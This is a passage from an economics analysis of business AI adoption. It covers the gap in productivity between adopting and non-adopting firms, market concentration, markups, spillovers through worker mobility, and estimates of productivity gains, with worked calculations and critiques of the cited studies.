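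In the 2023 survey, half of the 7,525 firms said that AI was not applicable to their business, while 8 percent said the same of cloud computing. Some of those firms have surely changed their minds about AI as the tools improved. Another 18.5 percent thought AI was applicable but had not tried it, 9.2 percent had tested it without using it, and only 8.6 percent were using it. Business services made up 26 percent of AI users but 17 percent of cloud users, and manufacturing made up 15 percent of AI users and 19 percent of cloud users. Cloud users were three-quarters of the sample and so resemble the economy as a whole.

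Among listed companies, the early adopters were already ahead. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links customer records for ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations, to the accounts of US public companies. Customers were larger and more valuable than other listed firms. They also spent more on research and on overheads such as sales and administration, which the study treats as signs of earlier investment in know-how. The comparison is imperfect because a company that uses another vendor's AI counts as a non-adopter. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI.

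In the same records, firms that had signed up by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with the product by March 2026. But deep adoption is still rare. Yu and colleagues found that it rose from 1 percent of the largest US listed companies in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025. A yes-or-no survey question about AI use doesn't distinguish these deep adopters from a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot.

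### The adopter gap and the spread across all firms

A wide adopter gap does not necessarily mean a wide spread of productivity. Let a share s of firms use AI, and let their average log productivity be d above that of the others. The overall average is then sd above the non-adopters' average, so adopters on average sit (1 − s)d above it and non-adopters sd below it. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives the variance between the groups:

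s(1 − s)²d² + (1 − s)s²d² = s(1 − s)d²

If productivity varies equally among adopters and non-adopters, its total variance is the variance within each group plus s(1 − s)d², where s is the share of firms that adopt AI and d is the gap in average productivity between the two groups. For a given gap, the added term is largest when half of firms adopt and zero when none or all do.

In US manufacturing, the ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to productivity at the 10th is 1.92. If log productivity is roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 25 log points. The table shows how a gain of 20 points from AI changes the ratio, depending on which firms get it.

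| Who gains 20 log points | Adopter gap afterwards | 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No firm | none | 1.92 |
| Half of firms, picked at random | 20 | 2.0 |
| Half of firms, already 30 points ahead | 50 | 2.3 |
| Half of firms, previously 30 points behind | −10 | 1.7 |
| Every firm | none | 1.92 |

AI raises each adopter's productivity by the same 20 points in every row, but the spread can widen, narrow or stay about the same depending on which firms adopt. Random adoption barely changes the spread because 20 points is small next to the existing differences between firms. When the leaders adopt, the gain adds to their existing lead. Because the formula squares the gap, widening it from 30 to 50 points increases the spread far more than widening it from 0 to 20.

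The evidence on which firms adopt AI points towards the row with the 2.3 ratio, but the row where laggards gain is also plausible. Hazan notes that in the call-centre study where AI raised average output by 14 percent, inexperienced staff improved by 35 percent and the most experienced hardly at all. A firm full of beginners might therefore gain more than a firm full of experts, provided that it adopts AI.

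With 20 percent of firms using AI, as in the EU, a random 20-point gain would already put the ratio at 1.98, so a higher share of adopters could raise it only slightly, to a peak of 2.01. Among large EU firms, 52 percent use AI and the between-group term is at its maximum, so further adoption would narrow the spread among them if the gap between adopters and non-adopters stayed the same. Among small firms, 17 percent use AI, so further adoption would widen the spread for some time.

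The calculation assumes that productivity varies as much among adopters as among non-adopters, which doesn't hold when gains are uncertain, as in Brodzicki. Suppose half of the randomly picked adopters gain 40 points and the other half gain nothing. The average gap between adopters and non-adopters is still 20 points, but the ratio rises to 2.2 instead of 2.0. Uneven success among adopters then adds twice as much variance as the gap between adopters and non-adopters.

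The 90/10 ratio, the usual measure of spread, can also stay the same despite a large change. If only the most productive 5 percent of firms adopt AI and gain 20 points each, the ratio does not move, because neither the 90th nor the 10th percentile firm has AI. The productivity gap between adopters and other firms would still grow from 55 points to about 75.

### When a firm changes groups

The average productivity of adopters and of non-adopters can change even if no firm's productivity does. Suppose four non-adopters are 0, 10, 20 and 30 log points more productive than the weakest firm, and two adopters are 40 and 60 log points more productive. The averages are 15 for non-adopters and 50 for adopters. If the firm at 30 then subscribes to an AI service that doesn't change its productivity, the non-adopters' average falls to 10 because they have lost their most productive firm, and the adopters'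 average falls to about 43 because the new adopter is less productive than the other two.

Someone comparing the two surveys might conclude that AI had stopped working for its users and that competition was hurting non-adopters. If the firm at 40 instead gives up AI, the average rises to 20 among non-adopters and 60 among adopters, and both groups seem to be doing better.

Under a strict cutoff, many firms switch from non-adopters to adopters as AI gets cheaper and the cutoff falls, which changes the average productivity gap between the two groups. With the same normal distribution, the top tenth of firms lead the rest by about 50 log points, the top half lead the bottom half by about 41, and the top nine-tenths lead the bottom tenth by about 50. So even if AI had no effect on productivity, the adopter gap would shrink by about 9 points as adoption spread from a tenth of firms to half, then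 widen by the same amount as it spread to nine-tenths. A study can avoid this problem by sorting firms once, at the start, and following the same firms afterwards.

### Automation at the frontier and at the bottom

Joseba Martinez of London Business School has made the best-known version of the argument that it matters which firms adopt AI. *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*, first published in Forbes in May 2025, argues that when only frontier firms automate further, they pull away from the rest and keep more of the gains as profit. When lagging firms automate, wages rise across the industry, because the least productive firms had been holding down the wage floor. The formal model is in his 2021 paper *Putty-Clay Automation*, which is about robots and other machines and predates ChatGPT.

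In the model, making one unit of a good takes a fixed list of tasks. A machine does a fraction a of them and a worker does the rest. Output per worker is proportional to

1 / (1 − a)^γ

where γ, which is above 1, measures how much workers gain from having fewer tasks to do. Before a company installs a machine, engineers can design it to do any feasible set of tasks, as a potter can shape putty. Afterwards its abilities are fixed like baked clay. Old and new machines therefore run side by side, and firms differ in productivity because their machines do.

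A firm stays in business only if its output per worker covers the wage. The wage therefore determines how automated a firm must be to survive. When more automated firms expand and hire, they bid up wages, and the least automated firms close.

The ratio of the best firm's productivity to the worst firm's is ((1 − a_w)/(1 − a_h))^γ, where a_h and a_w are the fractions of tasks that machines do at the most and least automated firms. The table applies Martinez's formulas with illustrative levels of automation and a γ of about 3.4, the value his US calibration implies.

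| | Tasks automated, best firm | Tasks automated, worst firm | Best firm's productivity relative to worst's | TFP of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 15% | 3.3 | 100 |
| The frontier advances alone | 46% | 15% | 4.7 | 111 |
| The bottom catches up too | 46% | 24% | 3.3 | 144 |

An advance at the frontier widens the distribution and raises TFP by 11 percent. When the bottom catches up, the distribution returns to its old width and TFP rises by another 29 percent. The second gain is larger because most of the machines in this calibration are at the less automated end.

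Once automation at the frontier is far enough along, the long-run productivity gap between the best and worst firms depends on how easily the most automated firms can grow relative to the rest, not on how advanced the frontier is. Martinez also interprets this ease of growth as the speed of diffusion. Slower diffusion widens the gap permanently. Halfway through the range of that parameter, the best firm would be 4 times as productive as the worst instead of 3.3 times.

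The paper and the article differ on how the bottom of the distribution catches up. The article describes lagging firms that upgrade their technology, and in London Business School's *How AI is widening the productivity gap* (2025), Martinez recommends policies that help them do so. In the paper, a firm keeps the technology it was born with, and the bottom rises because the least automated machines go out of use and investment flows to better ones. Both mechanisms have the same arithmetic effect on the distribution, but a subsidy that kept the weakest firms in business without improving them would slow the process the paper describes.

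The model also does not determine how long the gap lasts. Martinez found both fast and slow adjustment paths, and he focused on the slow ones because the fast ones implied implausible movements in interest rates and investment. On the slow path, workers' share of income falls for about 25 years and then recovers even more slowly, but he chose the size of the shock to match its fall in the US data between 1987 and 2013.

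AI only partly fits the clay half of the metaphor. A robot arm keeps its original design, whereas a firm that subscribes to an AI service automatically gets a better model whenever the vendor releases one. Lagging firms that buy AI tools may therefore keep up with the frontier in the technology itself but fall behind in what they have built around it, as would happen to a rival that had KPMG's assistant but no archive.

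## How adopters affect their rivals, entry and market concentration

When a firm adopts AI, it also affects the firms that don't. It may take their customers or bid up the price of their inputs, but it may also train workers whom those firms later hire. These side effects change the adopter gap. If AI raises adopters' productivity by 5 log points and lowers other firms' productivity by 2, the gap widens by 7 points, and comparing the two groups overstates AI's effect on adopters. If the other firms instead gain 2 points from the adopters, the comparison shows a gain of only 3.

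### Lost customers and dearer inputs

Economists call the loss of customers to a rival's innovation business stealing. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, give a formula for it in a market where each firm sells its own version of a product. When a rival improves its version, a firm's profit before overheads changes by the fraction

−(θ − 1) · σ · Δq

where θ is the elasticity of demand, σ is the rival's share of the market's sales and Δq is the size of the improvement. With an elasticity of 4, a rival that has 20 percent of the market and uses AI to make its product 10 percent better costs every other firm about 6 percent of its profit. A rival with 2 percent of the market costs them only 0.6 percent. Non-adopters therefore lose more when the adopters are large, as they usually are.

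Every firm in the formula loses the same percentage of its earnings before overheads, but only the weak ones close. With overheads of $100,000 a year, a firm that earns $105,000 before overheads can't cover them after a 6 percent loss, while one that earns $1 million stays open with lower earnings. Firms that stay open with fewer customers may also become less productive, because they spread the same staff and machines over less output. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, put this productivity loss at 0.7 percent of TFP.

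Rivals' innovations can also raise a firm's costs. As more firms adopt a method, they compete for the specialists it requires, which raises the wages they all have to pay. A small insurer may have to pay its data engineers more because larger insurers are building AI systems. This hurts firms most when they depend on these specialists more than their competitors do.

Kakhbod and colleagues measured how exposed listed US firms were to both effects between 1997 and 2019 by using language models to compare the technologies in each firm's annual reports with other firms' recent patents. Firms that were one standard deviation more exposed had profit growth about 11 percent lower over the next year and 29 percent lower over five years. Their revenue, market share, workforce and capital also fell relative to other firms'.

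Industries with more displacement did not have faster average productivity growth, but growth varied more across their firms. The 90/10 gap in one-year growth of revenue per employee was 56 log points wider in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed. This does not show that productivity levels moved apart, because levels would have converged if the laggards were growing fastest. The displacement measure also covers all patented innovation, not only AI, and misses firms that win customers with AI they subscribe to, such as a chatbot.

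### How exits can hide a widening gap

Suppose an industry has five firms, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 log points on a productivity scale. The top two adopt AI and gain 10 points each, and the weakest firm loses its customers to them and closes. The distance from the best firm to the worst falls from 100 points to 85, because the worst is now the firm at 25. Among the four survivors, however, that distance grows from 75 points to 85. The adopter gap, the difference between the average productivity of adopters and non-adopters, falls from 62.5 points to 60, even though AI raised only the adopters' productivity.

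The 90/10 ratio can mislead in the same way. Under a normal distribution that matches the US manufacturing ratio of 1.92, closing the weakest tenth of firms cuts the ratio to 1.76. AI could then raise the top firms' productivity by almost 9 log points without pushing the ratio above 1.92.

How long the narrowing lasts depends on which firms enter. The spread widens again if new firms start near the bottom of the distribution, where they replace the firms that closed. New firms that start out with AI may enter higher up, which would keep the distribution narrower.

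### Why concentration may rise and then fall

Closures and lost customers also change concentration, the share of an industry's sales that its largest firms hold. In an incomplete draft paper, Firooz and colleagues study how concentration changes as AI spreads.

Each firm in their model sells its own variety of a product. A firm that pays a fixed cost can replace some of its ordinary workers with AI and workers who have AI skills. Only firms above a productivity cutoff find this worthwhile. Developers make the AI from data and energy. The supply of energy is fixed. Data are a by-product of making goods, and every firm sells its data to the developers, whether or not it uses AI. New developers enter as long as they can cover the cost of entry.

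Extra demand for AI attracts more developers, which lowers its price, but it also raises the prices of energy and data, which makes AI more expensive. In the calibrated model the second effect is stronger, so when a lower fixed cost leads some firms to adopt AI, its price rises for everyone else. The assumption of a fixed energy supply makes this result more likely, but that assumption is doubtful over a decade, because power companies can build more plants in that time.

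But when developers become more productive, AI gets cheaper. Large firms that already use it use more and expand, which raises concentration, while smaller firms start using it and win back sales, which lowers concentration. The table illustrates the two effects for an industry in which ten large firms sell 10 units each and ninety small firms sell 2 each. The numbers are not from the paper.

| Firms using AI | Sales gain of each user | Large firms' share of sales |
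|---|---|---|
| None | none | 35.7% |
| 10 large | 20% | 40.0% |
| 10 large, 10 small | 30% | 41.1% |
| 10 large, 60 small | 40% | 38.0% |

At first, the large firms' extra sales outweigh those of the few small firms that have adopted AI. Later, so many small firms have adopted it that the large firms' market share falls, even though they are still growing.

In the calibrated model, the sales share of the top tenth of firms peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put current US adoption at about 18 percent, using a Census Bureau survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), so they conclude that concentration should fall as AI spreads further.

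This conclusion is fragile. Firooz and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match the 18 percent adoption rate, and the closest fit gives 15.2 percent. That places today's economy almost exactly at the peak, so slightly different parameters could put it on either side.

The adoption rate at which concentration peaks probably also depends on how concentration is measured. When the fixed cost falls, the first new adopters belong to the top tenth of firms, so their growth raises that group's share. Later adopters are smaller firms that take sales from the top tenth. The share of the top 1 percent also rises and then falls in the model, but by the same reasoning it could peak at a much lower adoption rate.

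The model also leaves out firm exit. The number of goods producers is fixed, and "entry" means that an existing firm starts to use AI. If weak non-adopters closed, some of their customers would go to the large adopters, and concentration could rise for longer.

Data on ChatGPT Enterprise only partly fit the model. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among listed US companies, those in the top 5 percent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to be customers, which is consistent with a fixed cost of adoption. But larger customers used the product less per employee, which suggests that AI may not help large users expand as much as it does in the model.

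### US industries before and after 2019

Early evidence linked AI to rising concentration. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists each listed US company outside the technology sector employed between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation larger rise in a firm's share of AI workers was associated with about 20 percent more growth in sales and 18 percent more in employment. Most of the growth appeared after two or three years and seemed to come from new products, since these firms also registered more trademarks and product patents. Larger firms gained far more than smaller ones.

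Market concentration rose too. In industries with one standard deviation more AI investment, the largest firm's share of sales rose by an additional 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares, also rose.

Babina and colleagues tested for business stealing, in which adopters gain at the expense of other firms in their industry. Sales among listed firms grew 17 percent more in industries with one standard deviation more AI investment, whereas total sales would not have risen if adopters had only taken sales from rivals. So stealing within industries probably did not cancel out the gains, although individual non-adopters could still have lost heavily. The test also does not capture customers that one industry takes from another, as when a streaming service takes them from cinemas.

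Firooz and colleagues repeated the analysis with job advertisements and extended it to 2025. The table shows the changes associated with AI hiring growth one standard deviation higher, across just under 90 industries with at least five listed firms.

| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +26 log points | +0.6 log points |
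| Average markup | +5.2 log points | +4.2 log points |

The link with concentration was strong in the first period and had disappeared by the second. The later estimate for the largest firm's share has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. This updates the finding of Babina and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because their data end in 2018.

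The results fit a model in which concentration first rises with adoption and then falls, but they don't show the negative link that the model predicts after the peak. The concentration measures also leave out private firms, so they miss most of the small adopters that are supposed to win back sales.

Job advertisements may also have become a worse measure of AI use. In 2015, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire people to build it, but by 2025 it could subscribe to a service without advertising any AI jobs. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that measures of AI capture different activities and can lead to different conclusions. The link may have faded partly because AI hiring no longer identifies the industries that use AI most.

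### Markups and the case for a subsidy

A markup is the percentage by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. In Firooz and colleagues' model, a larger firm's customers are less sensitive to price, so it charges a higher markup. The elasticity of demand for a firm's product is

7.21 · q^(−0.24)

where q is the firm's output relative to the average, and the markup is 1 divided by the elasticity minus 1. A firm of average size charges 16 percent above cost, and one twice that size charges 20 percent. Suppose AI cuts an average-sized firm's cost per unit by 12.6 percent. With the rest of the market unchanged, the firm doubles its output and lowers its price by only 9.9 percent, so its markup rises from 16 to 20 percent.

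An adopter's lead can be hard to see in revenue data. In the same calculation, the firm becomes about 13 log points more efficient, but its revenue per unit of input rises by only 3, because customers get the rest through lower prices. Babina and colleagues found that AI investment was not associated with higher revenue-based productivity by 2018, or with a change in markups. This could mean that AI didn't make firms more efficient, or that they passed all of the savings on to customers. A later study, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), does find productivity gains.

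Cheaper AI keeps raising the average markup in the model because it lowers costs for all adopters. A fall in the fixed cost of adoption does not lower the costs of firms that already use AI. It raises the average markup while the new adopters are large, then lowers it as small firms with low markups gain sales. Firooz and colleagues infer that improvements in AI itself were the main driver, because the link between AI hiring and markups stayed positive in both periods.

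The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The link with markups disappears in 2010–2018 when the regressions include industries with fewer than five firms, although it remains in 2019–2025. The study also measures markups as sales relative to the cost of goods sold. A firm that replaced support staff with an equally expensive software subscription could appear to have raised its markup if its accounts recorded the staff as a cost of sales and the subscription as overhead.

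In the model, subsidizing AI adoption can raise welfare even though AI raises markups. Firms with high markups already produce less than is best for society, and AI developers, who charge 50 percent above cost, sell too little AI. A subsidy partly corrects both problems. The best rate is about 3 percent of adopters' revenue, which raises welfare as much as a 0.35 percent increase in consumption would. It also raises productivity and the average markup, and it lowers the top firms' share of sales by drawing in smaller adopters. Above that rate, welfare starts to fall, and a large enough subsidy lowers productivity because it attracts firms that gain too little from AI to justify the fixed cost.

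The calculation compares long-run outcomes, so it leaves out the losses firms risk while they adapt. A revenue subsidy would also go mostly to firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

### When a firm's own data improve its AI

The main argument for lasting concentration is a feedback loop. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how a firm with more users collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts more users. Suppose 1 percent more data makes a product 0.1 percent better, and a 1 percent better product attracts 4 percent more customers. Each 1 percent lead in customers then adds another 0.4 percent, which adds 0.16 percent, and so on. A firm that starts with 10 percent more customers than its rival ends up with about 17 percent more. If 1 percent more data made the product 0.25 percent better, the lead would grow without limit.

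The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the value of extra data declines. In Babina and colleagues' study, larger firms grew more strongly, which fits the feedback loop but would also fit a fixed cost of adoption.

Firooz and colleagues test the argument with a version of their model in which adopters improve their AI with their own data. Concentration still rises and then falls, and the best subsidy increases only to 4 percent.

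But data gives only a weak advantage in this version. Doubling a firm's data, with everything else unchanged, improves its combination of AI and skilled labour by about 6 percent. Size alone gives no cost advantage, because a firm that doubles its AI, workforce and output has twice as much data but also twice as much work for that data to improve. In reality, one archive can often improve a system for every customer at no extra cost, as with KPMG's records. The model does not cover this case, so it does not show whether concentration would still fall.

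Every firm in the model also sells its data on an open market. However, Babina and colleagues cite theoretical work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which firms hoard data because they fear creative destruction. Hoarding would make it harder for newcomers to build good AI. Giving customers control over their data may help newcomers, and Babina and colleagues cite evidence from financial services that it can encourage entry.

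Some technical advances favour small firms. Roxana Mihet, Kumar Rishabh and Orlando Gomes, cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that cheaper computing favoured large firms with a lot of data, while better methods of processing raw data, such as those behind large language models, helped smaller firms. Renting AI may also help newcomers, because they can use it without first raising the money to build a system. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues found little increase in capital per worker at typical adopters, which suggests that they mostly rent AI.

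### Know-how that moves with workers

A firm can rent AI without knowing how to use it well, and most people who know how work for earlier adopters. Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, used LinkedIn profiles to study how US listed companies in technology, professional services and advanced manufacturing acquired that knowledge. Most of the data concern predictive AI, the main kind that firms used in the 2010s. In the year a firm adopted AI, its tendency to hire from earlier adopters rather than other firms rose by about 15 percent. Hiring of managers and directors from earlier adopters rose immediately, while hiring of junior staff from them rose only after about four years. This suggests that new adopters first needed people who had introduced AI before.

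In Hobler's model, each firm employs at most one worker. When a firm and its worker switch to a new technology, they lose part of what they knew about the old one, so their output drops. If the firm hires a worker who has already used the new technology, it learns from them, and its output drops less than if it started from scratch.

At first, only the most productive firms adopt, about 1.5 percent of the total. Experienced workers are scarce, and their employers can outbid most rivals to keep them. As adoption spreads, experienced workers become easier to find, and each firm that hires one enlarges the pool that later employers can learn from. Half of firms have adopted after about 12 years, and nearly all after three decades. Output follows a J-curve and takes roughly 20 years to show clear gains.

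Poaching narrows the gap between adopters and non-adopters because the earlier adopter loses know-how that the hiring firm gains. The weakest firms benefit last because they can rarely outbid an adopter and must usually wait until experienced workers lose or leave their jobs.

Hobler then changes only the labour market, giving it the lower mobility and longer job tenure typical of many European countries.

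| | Mobile labour market (US) | Less mobile labour market (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers changing employer each quarter | 7.8% | 4% |
| Time until half of firms adopt | 11.6 years | 19.1 years |
| Long-run rise in output | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Welfare gain, relative to initial GDP | 26% | 17.5% |

Low mobility delays the long-run rise in output but does not make it smaller. Output is about 2 percent higher in the less mobile economy both before and after the transition, because workers and firms that stay together longer learn more from each other. But during the transition, non-adopters stay behind for years longer.

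These simulations predict a European lag in adoption that surveys do not show. Firooz and colleagues report that adoption in 2025 was slightly higher in the EU than in the US, although such surveys are hard to compare. Generative AI may also depend less on scarce specialists than predictive AI did. In the model, firms adopt faster and rely less on hiring from other firms when more of their existing knowledge carries over to the new technology.

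Hobler also finds a case for subsidising adoption, but only for a limited time. An early adopter trains workers who later help other firms, but has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to adopt. Once experienced workers are common, a subsidy mainly intensifies competition to hire them, and a persistent one can reduce welfare. Firooz and colleagues' 3 percent subsidy comes from a static model, which cannot be used to compare temporary and permanent policies.

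Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, estimate how much productivity firms gain from hiring other firms' AI workers. They tracked about 1.2 million AI workers between 2010 and 2023 and measured how AI-intensive the workers' previous employers were. They interpret their estimate to mean that, with the same labour, capital and materials, a listed firm sold about 0.5 percent more for each 100 percent increase in this measure, though the formula taken literally implies a slightly smaller effect. If a firm's new AI staff came from employers with ten times the share of AI workers, its output would be only 1.2 percent higher.

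Comparable estimates for traditional IT workers are 2 to 3 percent, but IT workers make up about ten times as large a share of the workforce as AI workers do. AI workers therefore bring two to three times as much relative to their numbers. A firm 20 log points behind would still close very little of the gap this way.

Wang and colleagues report that nearly all of the gain comes from hiring from firms that experiment a lot or have few layers of management. But they measure flatness by dividing a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which cannot exceed 12. A company with 120,000 staff and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a 60-person firm with three levels scores 20. The measure mostly captures size, so the result may instead show that workers from large firms bring more useful knowledge.

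The spillover estimate may also reflect better firms attracting better staff. Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by using differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. The corrected estimates are larger, but Wang and colleagues rely only on their direction. Firms that recruit from states with weak enforcement, such as California, may differ from others in many ways, though excluding firms based there barely changes the results.

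## Evidence on whether adopters become more productive

*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023), one of the first careful studies of the question, used survey data from German firms collected before ChatGPT existed and found that firms using AI were more productive than others. Later researchers have had much more data, but their estimates range from almost no effect to nearly double the revenue, partly because they compared different firms and defined AI use differently.

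### Why a raw comparison misleads

If the AI users in an industry are 36 log points more productive than the other firms, but were already 30 points ahead before any of them had AI, then AI probably accounts for about 6 points of the lead. The other 30 come from selection, meaning that the firms that chose AI differed from the others beforehand.

A raw comparison of adopters with other firms can make AI look better or worse than it is, because the firms that choose to adopt may already be more or less productive. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found more AI use at more productive firms. But Acharya and colleagues found that, among listed US companies with patents, adopters had lower average TFP than firms that never adopted.

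One remedy is to compare each adopter with a similar firm that did not adopt, as Rice and Guerrini did with companies' earnings calls. Another, entropy balancing, gives some non-adopters more weight so that on average they match the adopters in size, cash and other traits. Both methods correct only for what researchers can observe, so they would miss the effect of a new manager who buys AI and also makes other improvements.

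A difference-in-differences design instead subtracts the lead that adopters had before they adopted, which in the example leaves 6 points. This removes any lasting difference between the groups, including differences that researchers can't observe. But it assumes the lead would have stayed at 30 points without AI, and productivity leads usually fade. If firms tend to buy AI after a good year, when they have cash, their lead will shrink even if AI does nothing. If they buy it after a bad year, their recovery will look like a gain from AI. Researchers therefore check whether the adopters' lead was changing before they adopted.

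The design can also give wrong estimates when firms adopt in different years. Suppose an early adopter gains 3 points every year, and a later one gains 3 points in its first year with AI. Comparing the later adopter with the early one will show no effect, because both gained 3 points that year. A stacked design avoids this by comparing each year's new adopters only with firms that have not adopted yet.

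### What counts as using AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ more than tenfold across recent studies, according to Yotzov and colleagues. Their own estimate is 69 percent, averaged over the US, UK, Germany and Australia. In the UK, a government survey from early 2026 gives 32 percent, and a survey by Simply Business gives 47 percent for small businesses, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The surveys differ in their questions and in who answers them, and a finance director may know of a pilot project that another employee has not heard of.

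Other researchers measure AI adoption without surveys. Babina and colleagues used job advertisements, and Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's customer records. Shah and Cucculelli (2026) used the skills people list on LinkedIn to measure adoption at 1,800 manufacturers, and Acharya and colleagues recorded when firms installed AI products.

A measure of adoption that misses some users understates the productivity gain from AI. Suppose 50 of 100 firms use AI and each becomes 10 log points more productive. If job advertisements identify only 20 of them, the other 30 count as non-adopters and raise that group's average productivity by 3.75 points. The measured gap is then 6.25 points instead of 10.

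### Listed firms that installed AI products

The strongest evidence of a productivity gain among established companies comes from Acharya and colleagues. They study 2,600 listed US firms outside finance that filed at least one successful patent application between 2011 and 2021. A commercial database, compiled partly from interviews with senior IT managers and from vendors' customer lists, gives the year each firm first installed an AI product at any of its sites. Examples include TensorFlow, a toolkit for building machine-learning systems, and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. The first firms adopted in 2016, and 518 had adopted by 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

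Using a stacked design, Acharya and colleagues found that adopters filed 19 percent more patents than non-adopters three years after adoption, relative to their gap before adoption. Their TFP was 8.55 percent higher after one year and 8.87 percent higher on average over the years after adoption. Research spending rose, but employment, capital and operating costs as a share of sales did not change significantly.

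Adopters' productivity gain barely grew after the first year, so it looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity. That fits poorly with Acharya and colleagues' preferred explanation, that AI raises productivity by making research more effective. Adopters' lead in patenting became significant only two years after adoption, when most of the productivity gain had already appeared, and new inventions take further time to reach customers.

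The gain is also surprisingly large, because a firm counts as an adopter as soon as one site installs an AI product. If that site produces a tenth of the firm's value added and the other sites are unaffected, the site's productivity would have to rise by about 85 percent to raise the firm's by 8.5 percent. An idea from one laboratory can help every site, but probably not within a year. The installation may instead be the start of a wider overhaul, with a new strategy or new managers, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effects of the whole overhaul.

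Costs raise a similar doubt. A firm that sells $100 of goods and spends $50 on materials and $35 on staff has operating costs of 85 percent of sales. If it produces 8.5 percent more with the same staff and equipment, that share should fall to about 82 percent. The data don't show such a fall, perhaps because extra research spending or higher pay used up the saving, or because the data are too noisy.

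Acharya and colleagues tried to rule out selection in several ways. They found no sign that adopters were improving faster than other firms before they adopted, and entropy balancing did not overturn the patent results. They also treated randomly chosen firms as adopters and found no gain in patenting among them. This shows only that the method does not find gains where there are none. Selection bias arises when firms adopt AI for reasons related to their performance, and choosing adopters at random removes that relationship, so the test cannot detect the bias, although Acharya and colleagues take it as evidence against selection.

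They also used a firm's recruitment in 2010 from 44 universities strong in AI research as an instrumental variable. Firms that recruited more from these universities were more likely to adopt AI, and the gains in both patents and productivity remained. But those universities presumably also taught other kinds of computing well, and their graduates may have helped firms use cloud services and ordinary software. Because each firm's 2010 recruitment is fixed over time, this test can only compare firms with each other, not each firm with its own past.

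### What happened to the firms that did not adopt

The 8.87 percent figure is how much the gap between adopters and non-adopters widened, not how much adopters gained. Acharya and colleagues therefore ran a separate regression for non-adopters, and estimated that non-adopters' TFP fell by 0.7 percent. This puts the adopters' own gain at about 8 percent.

Part or all of the 0.7 percent loss could come from how the study measures productivity. Before calculating TFP, Acharya and colleagues subtract the industry's average for that year from each firm's value added, capital, labour and materials, so a firm's TFP is measured relative to the average firm in its industry. When adopters improve, they raise the average, and a non-adopter that has not changed falls relative to it. With a gap of 8.5 log points and 8 percent of firms using AI, non-adopters would appear to lose 0.7 points.

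An adoption rate of 8 percent is plausible for the middle of the period, since adoption rose from zero to 20 percent between 2015 and 2021. Unless the separate regression corrects for this, the estimated loss is not evidence that adopters harmed their rivals. The loss could still be real, because Kakhbod and colleagues found that firms exposed to rivals' patented innovations lose profit and market share.

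The loss matters a great deal for the economy-wide estimate. Let β be the rise in the gap between adopters and non-adopters, βₙ the change among non-adopters, and w and wₙ the two groups' shares of GDP. The effect on aggregate TFP is then roughly

w · β + (w + wₙ) · βₙ

The non-adopters' change multiplies both shares, because adopters gain β on top of that change. For illustration, suppose adopters produce 10 percent of GDP and the other firms in the calculation produce 20 percent. The adopters' relative gain adds 0.85 percent and the loss subtracts 0.21, leaving 0.64, close to Acharya and colleagues' figure of 0.61 percent. If the loss is an artefact, the true effect is noticeably larger.

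They compare this figure with forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth each year, but the 0.61 percent is a one-time gain in the level of productivity. At Daron Acemoglu's forecast of 0.064 percentage points a year, AI would take nearly a decade to add that much. At Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median forecast of 0.68 points a year, it would add about 7 percent over the same decade. The one-time gain is therefore close to the ten-year total under Acemoglu's forecast and about a tenth of the total under Aghion and Bunel's, although it covers only firms that had adopted AI by 2021 and the older kinds of AI they used.

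### What executives report

Researchers can ask executives how AI has affected their firms, which avoids having to find a comparable firm. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from their countries' central banks. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected labour productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

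The same executives expected larger gains over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, with output up 0.8 percent and employment down 0.7 percent. Nearly half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. If all the gains went to the 75 percent of firms that expected to be using AI by then, the average user would gain about 1.9 percent, a small fraction of the usual productivity gap between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of an industry.

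Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 748 executives, mostly chief financial officers at US firms. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. They also reported how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and those answers imply smaller gains in revenue per employee, of about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

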